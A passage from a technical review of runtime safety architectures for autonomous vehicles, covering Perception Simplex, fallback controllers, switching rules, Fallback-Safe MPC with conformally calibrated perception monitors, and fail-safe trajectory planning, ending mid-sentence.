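Bansal and colleagues run two layers side by side. The mission layer is a complete driving system, Apollo 5.0 in their tests. The safety layer finds obstacles in the lidar data by geometry alone and compares them with the mission layer's whenever either layer updates its detections. If the mission layer has not reported an obstacle, the safety layer checks whether that obstacle could reach the car's planned path before the car could stop, given how hard the obstacle might accelerate. If it could, the safety layer brakes.

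This logic combines a perception monitor, a test of task relevance and a fallback controller, but it covers only perception faults. If the mission layer detects a pedestrian but still drives towards her, the safety layer does not intervene.

The safety layer does not need to classify the obstacles it detects. Bansal and colleagues show this with a standard problem from control theory, in which a vehicle must reach a destination while staying out of the regions O₁, …, O_M that the obstacles occupy. Staying out of every region is the same as staying out of their union, so the vehicle can treat all the obstacles as one shape, without finding the boundaries between them.

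If the lidar algorithm overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car may hit it. An underestimate makes the car brake early, which is annoying but does not cause it to hit the obstacle. The tests therefore tolerated any underestimate but limited overestimates to 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance, or 2.1 m at 40 m.

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, works on one vertical column of lidar points at a time. It takes the lowest point to be on the road and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line from each point to the next:

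α = arctan(Δz/Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is near 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. When it changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks that point, and every point above it in the column, as part of an obstacle.

Suppose two beams strike an upright obstacle. The slope is 0° on the road, some angle α from the last road point to the first point on the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. The two changes in slope, α and 90° − α, add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. The algorithm must therefore detect any upright obstacle tall enough for two beams to strike, whatever kind of object it is. If only one beam strikes, detection depends on whether α exceeds the threshold. Bansal and colleagues extend the calculation to sloping surfaces, raised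 vehicle bodies, changes in gradient and small range errors. For the main lidar in Waymo's public driving dataset, the minimum detectable height stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m. They say nobody has yet done a comparable analysis for a neural detector.

The result holds only if the obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam, which for that lidar means about 10 cm at 40 m. At least one beam must also strike the road in front of the obstacle, so anything within 6.7 m of the roof-mounted sensor needs additional, lower lidars. Finally, every beam that hits something solid must produce a measurable return, which rain, fog, dust and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent.

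For bad weather, Bansal and colleagues suggest shortening the lidar's range in proportion to how strongly the air weakens the beam. Under this rule of thumb, haze cuts the range from 75 m to 7.5 m. The rule probably exaggerates the loss because it leaves out the normal weakening of a returning beam with distance, which limits the range even in clear air. It also does not cover the blockage and false obstacles that Walz and colleagues measured in spray. The 40 m range in the spray example is therefore an assumption that a manufacturer would have to check by testing.

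### A speed limit from the detection range

Bansal and colleagues cap the car's speed so that its stopping distance never exceeds the verified range. Setting v·t + v²/(2a) equal to the range d and solving for v gives

v = √((at)² + 2ad) − at.

For the car in spray, this is √324 − 2 = 16 m/s, the limit given earlier. If the car also keeps 2.1 m in reserve to cover the largest distance error the tests allowed, the limit falls to 15.5 m/s. The table gives the limit for other ranges, with a delay of 0.5 s and no reserve.

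| Verified range | Highest safe speed at 4 m/s² | Highest safe speed at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 6.0 m/s (22 km/h) | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) | 14.3 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 40 m | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) | 21.6 m/s (78 km/h) |
| 75 m | 22.6 m/s (81 km/h) | 30.9 m/s (111 km/h) |

The verified range can be much shorter than the range on the lidar's data sheet. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 m, but the speed limit of 17.71 m/s, with braking at 7.5 m/s², corresponds to a usable range of only about 21 m. The simulated lidar had 32 beams, half as many as Waymo's, and beams spread apart with distance. Farther out, the analysis could not guarantee that they would hit the back of a saloon car, taken as 0.75 m high.

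The car must already be below the limit when the fault occurs, but the car in spray is going too fast, at 20 m/s. If a stationary obstacle appears 40 m ahead before the car has slowed down, the car will hit it at 12.6 m/s even with firm braking at 4 m/s². That crash would still be much less violent than one at 20 m/s.

The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. At 16 m/s, the car takes 4.5 s to stop. An oncoming car at 10 m/s travels 45 m in that time, which is more than the verified range.

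### Tests of Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues first checked the lidar algorithm against labelled recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes in Waymo's dataset. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away for the analysis to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison showed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these and might have missed 163. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The other ten came from consecutive frames showing the same vehicle, which the algorithm had split into two boxes, so they concluded that it had missed none of the objects.

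This is encouraging, but the 7,565 detections amount to far fewer independent trials because successive frames show the same vehicles from nearly the same angles. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves. The check covered missed obstacles but not false ones, and a safety layer that brakes for nonexistent obstacles endangers the traffic behind.

In the second test, a simulated car approached a stationary vehicle from distances of 10 to 100 m at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. The researchers deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's detections and compared the outcome with an ideal case in which the car braked from the start. Below the speed limit of 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were identical. Above it, the car crashed more often than in the ideal case. The speeds rose in steps of 5 m/s, so only three (5, 10 and 15 m/s) tested the guarantee.

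The calculated limit was also slightly too high. It was based on a computing delay of at most 10 ms, but the longest times measured for the safety layer's two steps add up to 48 ms. A 48 ms delay would lower the limit by about 0.3 m/s. This makes little difference in the simulation, but the guarantee depends directly on measuring the delay correctly.

### Keeping the fallback controller separate

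A fallback controller is little use if whatever disables the main software also disables the fallback. Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs on ordinary Linux in one virtual machine, while the simple controller, the decision module and the connections to the motors are in the other. If the network's output arrives late, the decision module can treat that as a fault and switch to the simple controller. Three members of the team report a job, board seats or shares at Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor.

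On the pendulum, a complete exchange between the two machines, including the network's computation, took at most 3.98 ms, just within the 4 ms control cycle. After a push that the network could not handle, the simple controller rebalanced the pendulum.

The second machine was a small rover that drove along a 20 m corridor. Its decision module used a lidar to measure the distance to obstacles ahead and to either side, and defined three zones of increasing danger. The outer two capped the rover's speed at 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost triggered a stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the module ordered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. In another run, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The zones limited the rover's speed near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision.

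These tests show that the switch works when the network gives bad commands. They are much weaker evidence about perception failures, because the rover's network and the decision module used the same three lidar distances, so a faulty lidar could mislead both. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults but did not build one. Neither they nor Bansal and colleagues tested a production car, so their results do not show how a manufacturer would set the rule for switching between a learned driving system and a simpler one.

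### When to switch back

Phan and colleagues list the logic for switching back among the parts their design adds to Simplex. At a minimum, the decision module should not hand back control if the high-performance controller's next action would take the machine out of R, because the forward rule would require it to switch again at once.

That minimum does not prevent repeated switching. Suppose the nominal system's target speed is 20 m/s, and the decision module switches to the fallback controller whenever the speed exceeds 16 m/s. The fallback controller brakes at 4 m/s² for one decision step of 0.1 s, lowering the speed by 0.4 m/s. The nominal system then takes over, accelerates at 1 m/s² and exceeds 16 m/s again 0.4 s later. Even without any brake delay, the two controllers would exchange control four times a second.

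With two thresholds, the decision module switches to the fallback controller at one value and back to the nominal system at a safer one. If the fallback controller keeps control until the speed falls to 14 m/s, it brakes for 0.5 s and the nominal system then accelerates for 2 s, which reduces the switching to less than once a second. The switching continues because the nominal system's target speed is still 20 m/s. Bansal and colleagues avoid this cycle by limiting the speed that the mission layer can request, so the car can stay at 16 m/s without changing controllers.

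For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues switch to the simple controller when xᵀPx reaches 1 and switch back only when it falls below 0.1. Because xᵀPx is quadratic, for control to switch back, the state must be less than about 32% (√0.1) of the way from the balance point to the edge of the ellipsoid.

After a perception fault, the vehicle needs evidence that perception has recovered, as well as a safe speed and distance, before the nominal system drives again. The pendulum's simple controller improves the quantity that the decision module measures, but braking does not clear spray from a camera. A car at 10 m/s may be well inside R while spray still blocks its camera. To check for recovery, the vehicle could keep the nominal system running without letting it control the car, and compare its detections with those of the lidar algorithm.

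An alternative is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback controller must keep control. The simplest version runs for a fixed time after the switch. A stricter version starts again at every new alarm, which works badly with a noisy monitor. If each frame has a probability q of being free of alarms, the average wait for n clear frames in a row is

(1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q)qⁿ)

frames, provided that the frames are independent. Take n = 4 and the two false-alarm rates of the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues. At 23.9%, the setting that catches half of the misses, the average wait would be about 8 frames. At 75.9%, the setting that catches 95%, it grows to about 390 frames. Real false alarms tend to come in runs, so these figures are rough, but a monitor that is sensitive enough to catch most faults could keep the vehicle in its fallback mode almost indefinitely.

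A brief delay before trusting perception again usually adds some time to the trip. Designers should be wary of applying the same delay to the first switch, because the car can use up its stopping distance before it reacts to the alarm. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a study of recovery in simulated driving, includes a comparison system that slows down only after three uncertain updates in a row. In one encounter with a pedestrian, the warning ended before the third update, and the car hit her.

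Blending the two controllers' commands avoids an abrupt change. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* proposes weights that can vary between 0 and 1. However, the safety argument depends on the simple controller having full control. If the simple controller commands braking at 4 m/s² and the nominal system commands none, equal weights produce 2 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car then needs 110 m to stop, including the delay, instead of 60 m. Blending is worse for steering, because the average of a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right is straight ahead. If designers use a blend, the simple controller should have full weight by the time the car reaches the edge of R.

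### Retraining while the simple controller drives

Phan and colleagues also use the switch to improve the neural controller. When the neural controller proposes an action that would take the machine out of R, the simple controller takes over and the system adds the rejected action to a pool of training examples. An adaptation module retrains the network during operation. Phan and colleagues prefer a form of reinforcement learning with a reward that penalises unrecoverable actions and favours recoverable ones that perform well. The same switching rule still applies to the retrained network, which limits the harm if the training makes it worse.

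This approach suits a controller that acted badly on correct information. After a perception failure, the controller's action may have been reasonable given the information it received. Suppose the detector misses a stopped lorry and the planner keeps its speed. Penalising the planner for this in training may teach it to brake on roads that look empty, while the detector still misses lorries. The detector needs correcting, but retraining it requires a reliable label for what was there. A lidar algorithm that reports only whether an obstacle exists provides part of that label.

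Retraining in service also weakens the evidence the maker gathered before release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that online adaptation can weaken constraints that engineers have already validated or cause behaviour to drift. It recommends that every updated model have a traceable version and new evidence that its risk remains acceptable. This would be hard to do for a car that retrained itself on the road, so makers have good reason to retrain offline.

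### Rules for resuming the trip

The table compares *Perception Simplex* with three proposals from 2026.

| Design | When the nominal system regains control | What limits repeated switching |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | When the mission layer detects the missed obstacle, or the risk of collision ends | No separate threshold or dwell time in the decision logic |
| Nesti and colleagues, pendulum | When xᵀPx falls below 0.1 | The distance between the two thresholds |
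| Nesti and colleagues, rover | After a stop, when a human operator acknowledges it | The operator |
| *AutoAgent0* | When a rule-based verifier accepts one of its plans | Recovery manoeuvres that try to get past the cause |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | When the cause is resolved and the system has renewed permission to act | A limit on automatic attempts |

Bansal and colleagues describe a deer jumping into the road. If the mission layer misses it, the safety layer brakes. As soon as the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. They argue that swerving might cause a worse collision, and that only the mission layer can weigh the alternatives once it has detected the deer.

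The brakes can also release when the safety layer no longer counts the obstacle as a risk, which is harder to defend. The safety layer counts an obstacle as a risk only if a collision is possible before the car could stop. As the car slows, its stopping time shrinks, reaching zero when the car is stationary. As printed, the logic would then release the brakes even though the mission layer still had not detected the obstacle. The car could creep forward, brake and creep forward again. Elsewhere, *Perception Simplex* describes the trip as abandoned until the mission layer's fault is resolved, so an implementation should hold the brakes until then.

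The rover's rule prevents such a cycle by keeping the rover stopped until a person allows it to continue. This is reasonable in a laboratory corridor, but on a road someone has to be available to respond, and the stopped car is a hazard until they do.

*AutoAgent0* goes furthest towards resuming automatically. It surrounds a learned driving model with a verifier that checks proposed trajectories for problems including collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress. If the verifier rejects every trajectory, a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text) chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or passing on one side, which the verifier must also approve. The learned model resumes driving once it proposes a trajectory that passes the verifier's checks.

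In tests in the CARLA simulator, how the car resumed driving after an alarm mattered as much as the switch to the fallback. With braking as the only fallback, the system intervened 54.2 times per kilometre, or about once every 18 m. The car completed 74.0% of its routes successfully, with 0.050 collisions per route. With recovery manoeuvres to get it moving again, interventions fell to 20.3 per kilometre and successful routes rose to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route. The driving model on its own completed 63.4% of routes successfully, with 0.445 collisions per route.

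The recovery planner is also slow and complex. With Claude Opus 5 as the vision-language model, the median response took 4.69 s, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 94 m. The planner could help a stopped car continue its trip, but a faster controller would have to stop the car first.

The verifier needs information about what is on the road before it can hand back control, and in *AutoAgent0* that information comes partly from learned detectors. If the detectors miss a pedestrian, the verifier may accept a plan that hits her. When the researchers gave the verifier the simulator's true scene, successful routes rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. A lidar check like that of Bansal and colleagues could veto plans that would hit an undetected pedestrian within the check's verified range.

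## Planning so that a safe fallback always exists

A fallback controller can keep a vehicle safe only if it takes over early enough. The car in spray was already going too fast when its alarm went off. *Perception Simplex* avoids this problem by limiting speed during normal driving. A speed limit is enough when the fallback is to brake in a straight line, but some fallbacks also depend on the vehicle's position.

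Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera-based perception fails. Landing is safe over a field but not over a busy road. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a 2 m wide strip of unsafe ground. A simple controller that planned its landing only after the vision failed could not reach safe ground and crash-landed on the strip. Their controller kept a landing on the near side available, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan for landing on the far side.

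The method extends model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model of the vehicle to find the commands for the next few seconds that give the best predicted result within set limits. The controller carries out only the first command, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

### Two plans with the same first action

The designer first decides how much perception error the vehicle will tolerate. If x is the vehicle's true state and x̂ is the perception system's estimate, the error is e = x − x̂, and the set E contains every acceptable error. Any error outside E counts as a perception fault. In a test with a taxiing aircraft, E allowed errors of up to 7° in heading and 1.3 m in the estimated distance from the runway's centre line. A larger E triggers the fallback less often but forces the vehicle to keep wider margins in normal operation.

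After a fault, the vehicle has only the measurements y = g(x) that do not depend on the failed perception. The drone still has its orientation and velocity from internal sensors, and the aircraft has its speed. These measurements do not determine the full state, so neither vehicle can simply carry on without its camera.

The vehicle therefore needs somewhere to go where it can stay safe with y alone. A recovery set X_R is a set of safe states with a recovery policy π_R such that

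f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every w in W,

where f is the model of the vehicle's motion and W contains the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that the designer expects. A vehicle that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. The idea resembles the set R in the Simplex rule, except that the recovery policy may use only y. For the drone above the road, the recovery set consists of all landed states away from the unsafe strip, and the policy is to leave the motors off. A recovery set does not have to be a stop. In another simulation the drone was landing when its vision failed, and the recovery set was open air at a height of at least 2 m, where it could keep climbing.

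At every step, Fallback-Safe MPC computes a nominal plan, which pursues the vehicle's task, and a fallback plan, which uses only y. The fallback plan must stay within the safety limits and end in the recovery set for every disturbance in W and every perception error in E. Both plans must begin with the same action, because an alarm may come after the vehicle has taken it. If an alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle is already following the fallback plan. If none comes, the only loss is any task performance the vehicle gave up by taking an action that fit both plans.

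Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle and plans every 0.1 s. Its perception system reports distances to within 2 m, and its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² after the usual half-second delay. If the shared action is to hold the speed, the car covers 2 m during that action, 10 m during the delay and 50 m while braking. The total is 62 m, so with 2 m added for perception error, the car may hold its speed only while the reported distance is at least 64 m. At a reported distance of 63 m, it has to start slowing down even though nothing has failed.

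Suppose the car plans its fallback only after the alarm, and the planning takes half a second. The car travels another 10 m before it brakes. If the obstacle is 62 m away when the last normal action begins, the car hits it at about 9 m/s.

After an alarm, a vehicle with Fallback-Safe MPC ignores the perception estimates. It carries out the rest of the most recent fallback plan it computed before the alarm and then follows the recovery policy, so it does not have to solve an optimisation problem during the emergency.

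### Why the fallback plan stays valid

The safety proof works by induction. Suppose that at time t the controller has a valid pair of plans and the perception error is within E. The vehicle carries out the shared action. If an alarm comes at t + 1, the rest of the fallback plan takes the vehicle into the recovery set, because the plan allows for every tolerated error in the last estimate and every expected disturbance.

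If no alarm comes, the controller needs a new pair of plans. It can always build a valid fallback plan by taking the unused part of the old one and adding one step of the recovery policy at the end. The old plan ended in the recovery set and the policy keeps the vehicle there, so the extended plan ends there too. The controller will often find a better plan.

The proof assumes a valid plan at the start and no alarm at the first step. More importantly, it assumes that the alarm comes no later than the first step at which the error leaves E. If the alarm comes one step late, the controller has already replaced its good fallback plan with one that starts from a wrong estimate.

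The method also has two technical limits. First, in the road-crossing and aircraft examples, an ordinary perception error can put the estimated state outside the recovery set when the true state is inside it, so the controller may find no valid plan. Sinha and colleagues then trigger the fallback as if an alarm had gone off, and they report that this caused no problems in the drone simulations. Second, the controller must calculate every state the vehicle could reach under the plan. Standard solvers handle the resulting problem well for linear models, but for nonlinear models Sinha and colleagues propose checking the plan against a sample of possible errors and disturbances, which only approximates the guarantee.

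### Calibrating the monitor on first failures

The monitor has to raise its alarm in time. Sinha and colleagues start with any anomaly score meant to rise when perception becomes unreliable, and use conformal prediction to choose the alarm threshold. They do not assume that the monitor is already good at raising timely alarms.

Conformal prediction normally needs examples that are independent, or at least interchangeable. Successive moments of one drive are neither, because a camera that is blocked now will probably still be blocked a tenth of a second later. Sinha and colleagues therefore take only one moment from each recorded run, the first at which the perception error leaves E. These moments are independent because the runs are. The first failure is enough for the safety proof, since the vehicle never returns to normal control after an alarm.

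Let A be the set of anomaly scores at these first failures and |A| their number. During a new run, the monitor counts how many scores in A are higher than the current one. If there are k, it calculates

q = (k + 1)/(|A| + 1)

and raises an alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is a risk level that the designer chooses. (The monitor breaks ties at random.) With 39 recorded failures and δ = 0.05, it stays silent only if at least 38 of the 39 had a higher score. By the same ranking argument as for the lidar's distance errors, two of the 40 possible places for a new failure produce no alarm, so the monitor misses 2/40, or 5%, of failures from the same source.

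The general bound is

Pr(missed alarm, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV.

The term 1/(|A| + 1) allows for rounding when the chosen risk does not match a whole number of places. TV is the total variation distance, which measures distribution shift as the largest difference between an event's probability under the recorded conditions and its probability under the new ones. It lies between 0 and 1. One sentence in the paper describes δ + 1/(|A| + 1) as the minimum probability of a timely warning, but in the theorem and its proof it is an upper limit on the probability of a missed alarm.

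If conditions do not change and the designer wants the whole bound to equal ε, the risk level must be δ = ε − 1/(|A| + 1), which is positive only if the number of failures, |A|, is greater than 1/ε − 1. With fewer failures, the monitor can meet the target only by raising an alarm every time.

| Permitted share of missed faults | Recorded failures needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
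| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |

At these minimum numbers, the monitor raises an alarm unless the current score is lower than the score at every recorded failure. A single failure with an unusually low score would then cause many false alarms. With more recorded failures, the monitor can exclude such outliers.

The table counts failures rather than runs, so if a perception system fails about once in 1,000 hours of driving, a maker needs about 20,000 hours to collect 20 failures. The maker also needs to know the vehicle's true state throughout. A simulator provides this automatically, but a test car can only get it from a better reference system. However, the number of failures needed does not depend on the size of the neural network, so calibrating a monitor for a new place can take far less data than retraining the network for it.

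The percentage applies only to runs in which perception fails. If one run in 100 contains a fault and the monitor misses 5% of faults, an undetected fault occurs in one run in 2,000. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how long a run is and what happens after a missed fault. It would probably be too high for a car that makes several trips a day.

The bound is weakest under distribution shift. If a maker records failures in rain and snow and the car then drives into low winter sun, the total variation distance (TV) could be anything up to 1, and the bound may guarantee nothing. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tightly limit TV without further assumptions. They remove the term by recording the runs with Fallback-Safe MPC controlling the car and a monitor that is given the true error, then deploying the system in the same mix of conditions. This also keeps the recording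 runs safe, because the fallback takes over at every fault.

### The taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi along a runway at 5 m/s and stay within 6 m of the centre line. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. They trained this network on 40,000 labelled images, all from clear mornings, and ran the aircraft in conditions that could include darkness, rain, snow and motion blur. Each run began in clear weather. On average, in one run out of three, the view began to deteriorate after 13 to 19 seconds and was at its worst five seconds later.

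The fallback was to brake to a stop on the runway. For the anomaly score, Sinha and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the same clear images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is also unfamiliar to the perception network.

Calibration used 100 runs and testing used 900. The share of missed alarms stayed within the bound at every risk setting. False alarms, meaning fallbacks in runs where no perception fault occurred, were near zero for tolerances as low as 5%. With the tolerance at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that ended in a fallback, it would have left the runway without the intervention.

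The remaining stops, just under a fifth at most, were unnecessary because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. This is consistent with the low rate of false alarms, because the monitor detects errors that exceed the tolerance, whether or not they are task-relevant failures. An error of 1.5 m is a perception fault under the chosen E, but an aircraft near the centre line can stay on the runway despite it.

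The 100 calibration runs probably yielded at most about 33 failures, because only a third of them had degraded conditions and mild degradation may not have caused a fault. Thirty-three failures are enough for a 5% tolerance but not for 1%.

This is encouraging evidence for the calibration method, but it doesn't show how the method would perform in road traffic. The runway was empty, the aircraft moved at 18 km/h, and stopping was always safe. The faults were also easy to detect, because rain or darkness changes the whole image and the change took several seconds. When a detector misses one pedestrian on a clear day, the image may show no such change. If the anomaly score is poor, the calibrated monitor meets its guarantee on missed alarms by raising many false ones. The lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues also raises many false alarms when set to catch 95% of misses.

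### Fail-safe trajectories for road vehicles

A separate line of work, much of it at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), applies similar reasoning to cars in traffic. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Magdici and Althoff, describes a planner that always keeps an emergency manoeuvre available to stop the car without a collision. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, presents a later method that can check the output of any motion planner.

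The planner first proposes an intended trajectory, which avoids collisions if other road users behave in the most likely way. The method then uses reachability analysis to compute every position each of them could legally reach. Many intended trajectories cross these regions, but the early part is usually safe. The method therefore finds the time-to-react, the last moment on the intended trajectory when a collision-free escape is certain to exist. From there it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in an invariably safe state, one from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

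The car may follow the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react only if the system has found a fail-safe trajectory that takes over at that point. The system then plans again. Pek, Koschi and Althoff report in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that the car usually finds a new safe trajectory before it needs the old fail-safe one. Otherwise, it follows the old one, which already allows for everything other road users could legally do. This is the same induction as in Fallback-Safe MPC, but a failed search for a new plan, rather than a perception alarm, triggers the fallback.

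The method assumes that other road users obey the law, which keeps the regions they could occupy small enough to leave room to drive. If someone breaks a rule, the method drops that assumption for them. It also needs physical limits on how road users move. In their simulations, Pek and colleagues capped acceleration at 8 m/s² for vehicles but only 0.6 m/s² for pedestrians. At that rate, a person standing at the kerb moves 0.3 m in the first second. The fail-safe trajectory would not allow for someone who steps briskly into the road and moves further.

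The method has been tested more realistically than Fallback-Safe MPC. Pek and colleagues tested it in a motorway scenario, where the fail-safe trajectory swerved onto the shoulder, and in an urban scenario recorded by BMW. Pek and Althoff drove a BMW 7 Series and deliberately fed the system dangerous plans, including random steering and acceleration. They also measured how often the method would intervene in recorded city traffic, and concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) tested the method with a planner that did not account for other traffic, and the car still executed only safe trajectories in critical scenarios from real city streets.

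These tests show that the method can protect a car from a bad planner, but they provide little evidence that it can protect against bad perception, because the safety check relies on the list of detected obstacles. Pek and Althoff allow for errors in the measured positions and speeds, but they assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view.

A stored fail-safe trajectory could be very useful after a perception alarm because the car can follow it without further information about obstacles. Pek and colleagues propose keeping it in redundant memory so that the car can carry it out even if the computer that runs the safety check breaks down. The same arrangement would work for a perception failure if the last safety check used a correct list of obstacles, which again requires an alarm at or before the first serious error.

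The trajectory must end in a state that stays safe without the failed sensors. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a large language model chooses the manoeuvres, also computes fail-safe plans. It suggests that a plan on a motorway could reach an invariably safe state by, for example, handing over to an adaptive cruise controller that engineers have proved correct. This keeps traffic moving, but the controller has to measure the gap to the car ahead. Because an invariably safe state may depend on perception in this way, the controller's states form a recovery set only if the sensor for that gap still works after the failure.

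Other planners produce the second trajectory differently. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies its own fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one, and a verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids every position other road users could occupy in the worst case. *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Emam and Gerdts, 2025) runs an independent loop that computes a stopping trajectory in parallel, for use when the main optimiser takes too long. The controller takes the positions and speeds of all obstacles as given, so a perception failure would give both loops wrong data.

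### Contingency MPC for a known hazard

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) describes a controller that tracks the desired path while maintaining a second plan to avoid one particular hazard if it turns out to be real. In a later version for linear systems (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021), the nominal plan is optimized for performance, the contingency plan satisfies the additional limits that the hazard would impose, and the two plans share their first input. Sinha and colleagues cite the 2019 paper among the methods they build on.

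In the 2019 test, an automated research vehicle drove through a left-hand turn that might be covered in ice. The controller left the prescribed path to approach the turn more cautiously, which made the consequences of hitting ice much less severe. An ordinary controller would have followed the path and detected the ice only when the vehicle was already in the turn.

The hazard here is a loss of grip. The car needs advance warning that the turn may be icy, so *Contingency model predictive control for automated vehicles*, a Stanford dissertation on the method, relies on contextual warnings of possible hazards. The advantage is that the car gives up performance only where there is a warning. A perception failure often comes without one, so a designer using contingency MPC for it would have to treat failure as possible at every moment, which is roughly what Fallback-Safe MPC does. For predictable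 failures, such as glare when driving west at sunset, contingency MPC that relies on warnings might be enough.

### Which measurements survive

Fallback-Safe MPC assumes that the surviving measurements are exact and stay exact throughout the fallback. This is optimistic on a road, because wheel sensors give the wrong speed when a wheel locks or slips, which is more likely in the same rain and snow that disrupt cameras. A designer can add a margin for known measurement errors, but also has to consider that one cause may affect both kinds of sensor.

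Steering is harder than braking. Suppose a car loses track of its position in the lane and brakes over 60 m, using wheel and inertial sensors to hold its course. An initial heading error of only 1° would put it about 1 m to one side by the time it stops. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it would cross the line. The tolerance E must therefore be fairly tight for a car to stay in its lane without detecting the lane, whereas the aircraft could tolerate a 7° error because it moved slowly on a wide runway.

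Other road users are the greatest difficulty. A stop from 20 m/s takes 5.5 s, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 8 m. A fallback plan that uses only wheel speed cannot respond to the pedestrian's movements, so it would have to allow in advance for every place they might go. On a busy street, there may be no such plan above walking pace. Independent obstacle detection would help a great deal. If the lidar algorithm of *Perception Simplex* keeps working after the alarm, the fallback plan can include reactions to what it detects, so the car no longer has to rely on observations that are several seconds old.

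The recovery set may also be hard to find. Stopping on the runway was safe because nothing else was using it. On a motorway, a car stopped in a live lane is safe only if other drivers avoid it. If the designer treats their behaviour as a disturbance that could include hitting the car from behind, the stopped state does not belong to any recovery set.

### No return to normal control

Sinha and colleagues state that their framework does not permit a switch back to normal operation after a fault. This is because the calibration covers only the first failure in a run. After a fallback, the camera may be recovering or the weather may still be bad, and the anomaly scores may not resemble those at a first failure. The bound therefore does not apply to a second fault. An operator could restart the vehicle and count what follows as a new run, but that run would have to begin under the same mix of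 conditions as the recorded ones. A car that restarts in a rainstorm does not meet that requirement if every recorded run began in clear weather.

With the fail-safe trajectories of Pek and colleagues, the car resumes normal driving if the dangerous situation resolves during the emergency manoeuvre and it finds a new safe trajectory. The manoeuvres are chosen to be smooth so that such an interruption is less unpleasant for passengers. Resuming is reasonable when another driver caused the emergency and perception works. After a perception alarm it would be risky, because the danger also appears to have resolved when the detector stops detecting an obstacle that is still there.

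### The cost in performance

A vehicle that always keeps a fallback available sometimes has to drive more slowly. Sinha and colleagues adjust normal operation only as much as the fallback requires, but they do not report how much time this adds. The drone visibly slowed down before the road. In a city, a car that had to be able to stop without perception at any moment might slow down almost everywhere.

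*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that a comfortable emergency manoeuvre takes longer, so the planner has to predict further ahead, reject more plans and drive more cautiously. It uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. At 20 m/s, halving that deceleration would nearly double the distance the car has to keep clear. Harder braking shortens this distance but makes every false alarm more dangerous to the traffic behind. If the monitor often raises false alarms, the designer therefore has reason to choose gentle braking and low speeds.

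In a press release (TUM, 2020), Althoff, one of the developers of fail-safe trajectories, says that simulations based on everyday traffic showed no loss of driving performance. His claim concerns a car that can rely on its list of obstacles. The effect on performance is plausibly small in that case, because the car can delay its escape until the time-to-react. A car that also has to allow for a loss of perception has less freedom.

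In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the burden by changing what needs a safety proof. Many existing methods filter the main controller's commands and alter them near the edge of the safe region. Berrueta and colleagues leave the commands unaltered and prove that a trusted recovery controller is safe within a tube around a reference trajectory. A monitor switches to that controller before the vehicle leaves the tube. Simplex divides the work between controllers in the same way, as they acknowledge, but their proof also gives the rate at which the vehicle recovers.

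The proof uses contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories draw closer together over time. Let d(t) be the distance between the vehicle's state and the reference, measured in a way that suits the recovery controller. The tube contains every state with d ≤ r, and all of these states must be safe. If the vehicle switches at time τ while it is in the tube, then

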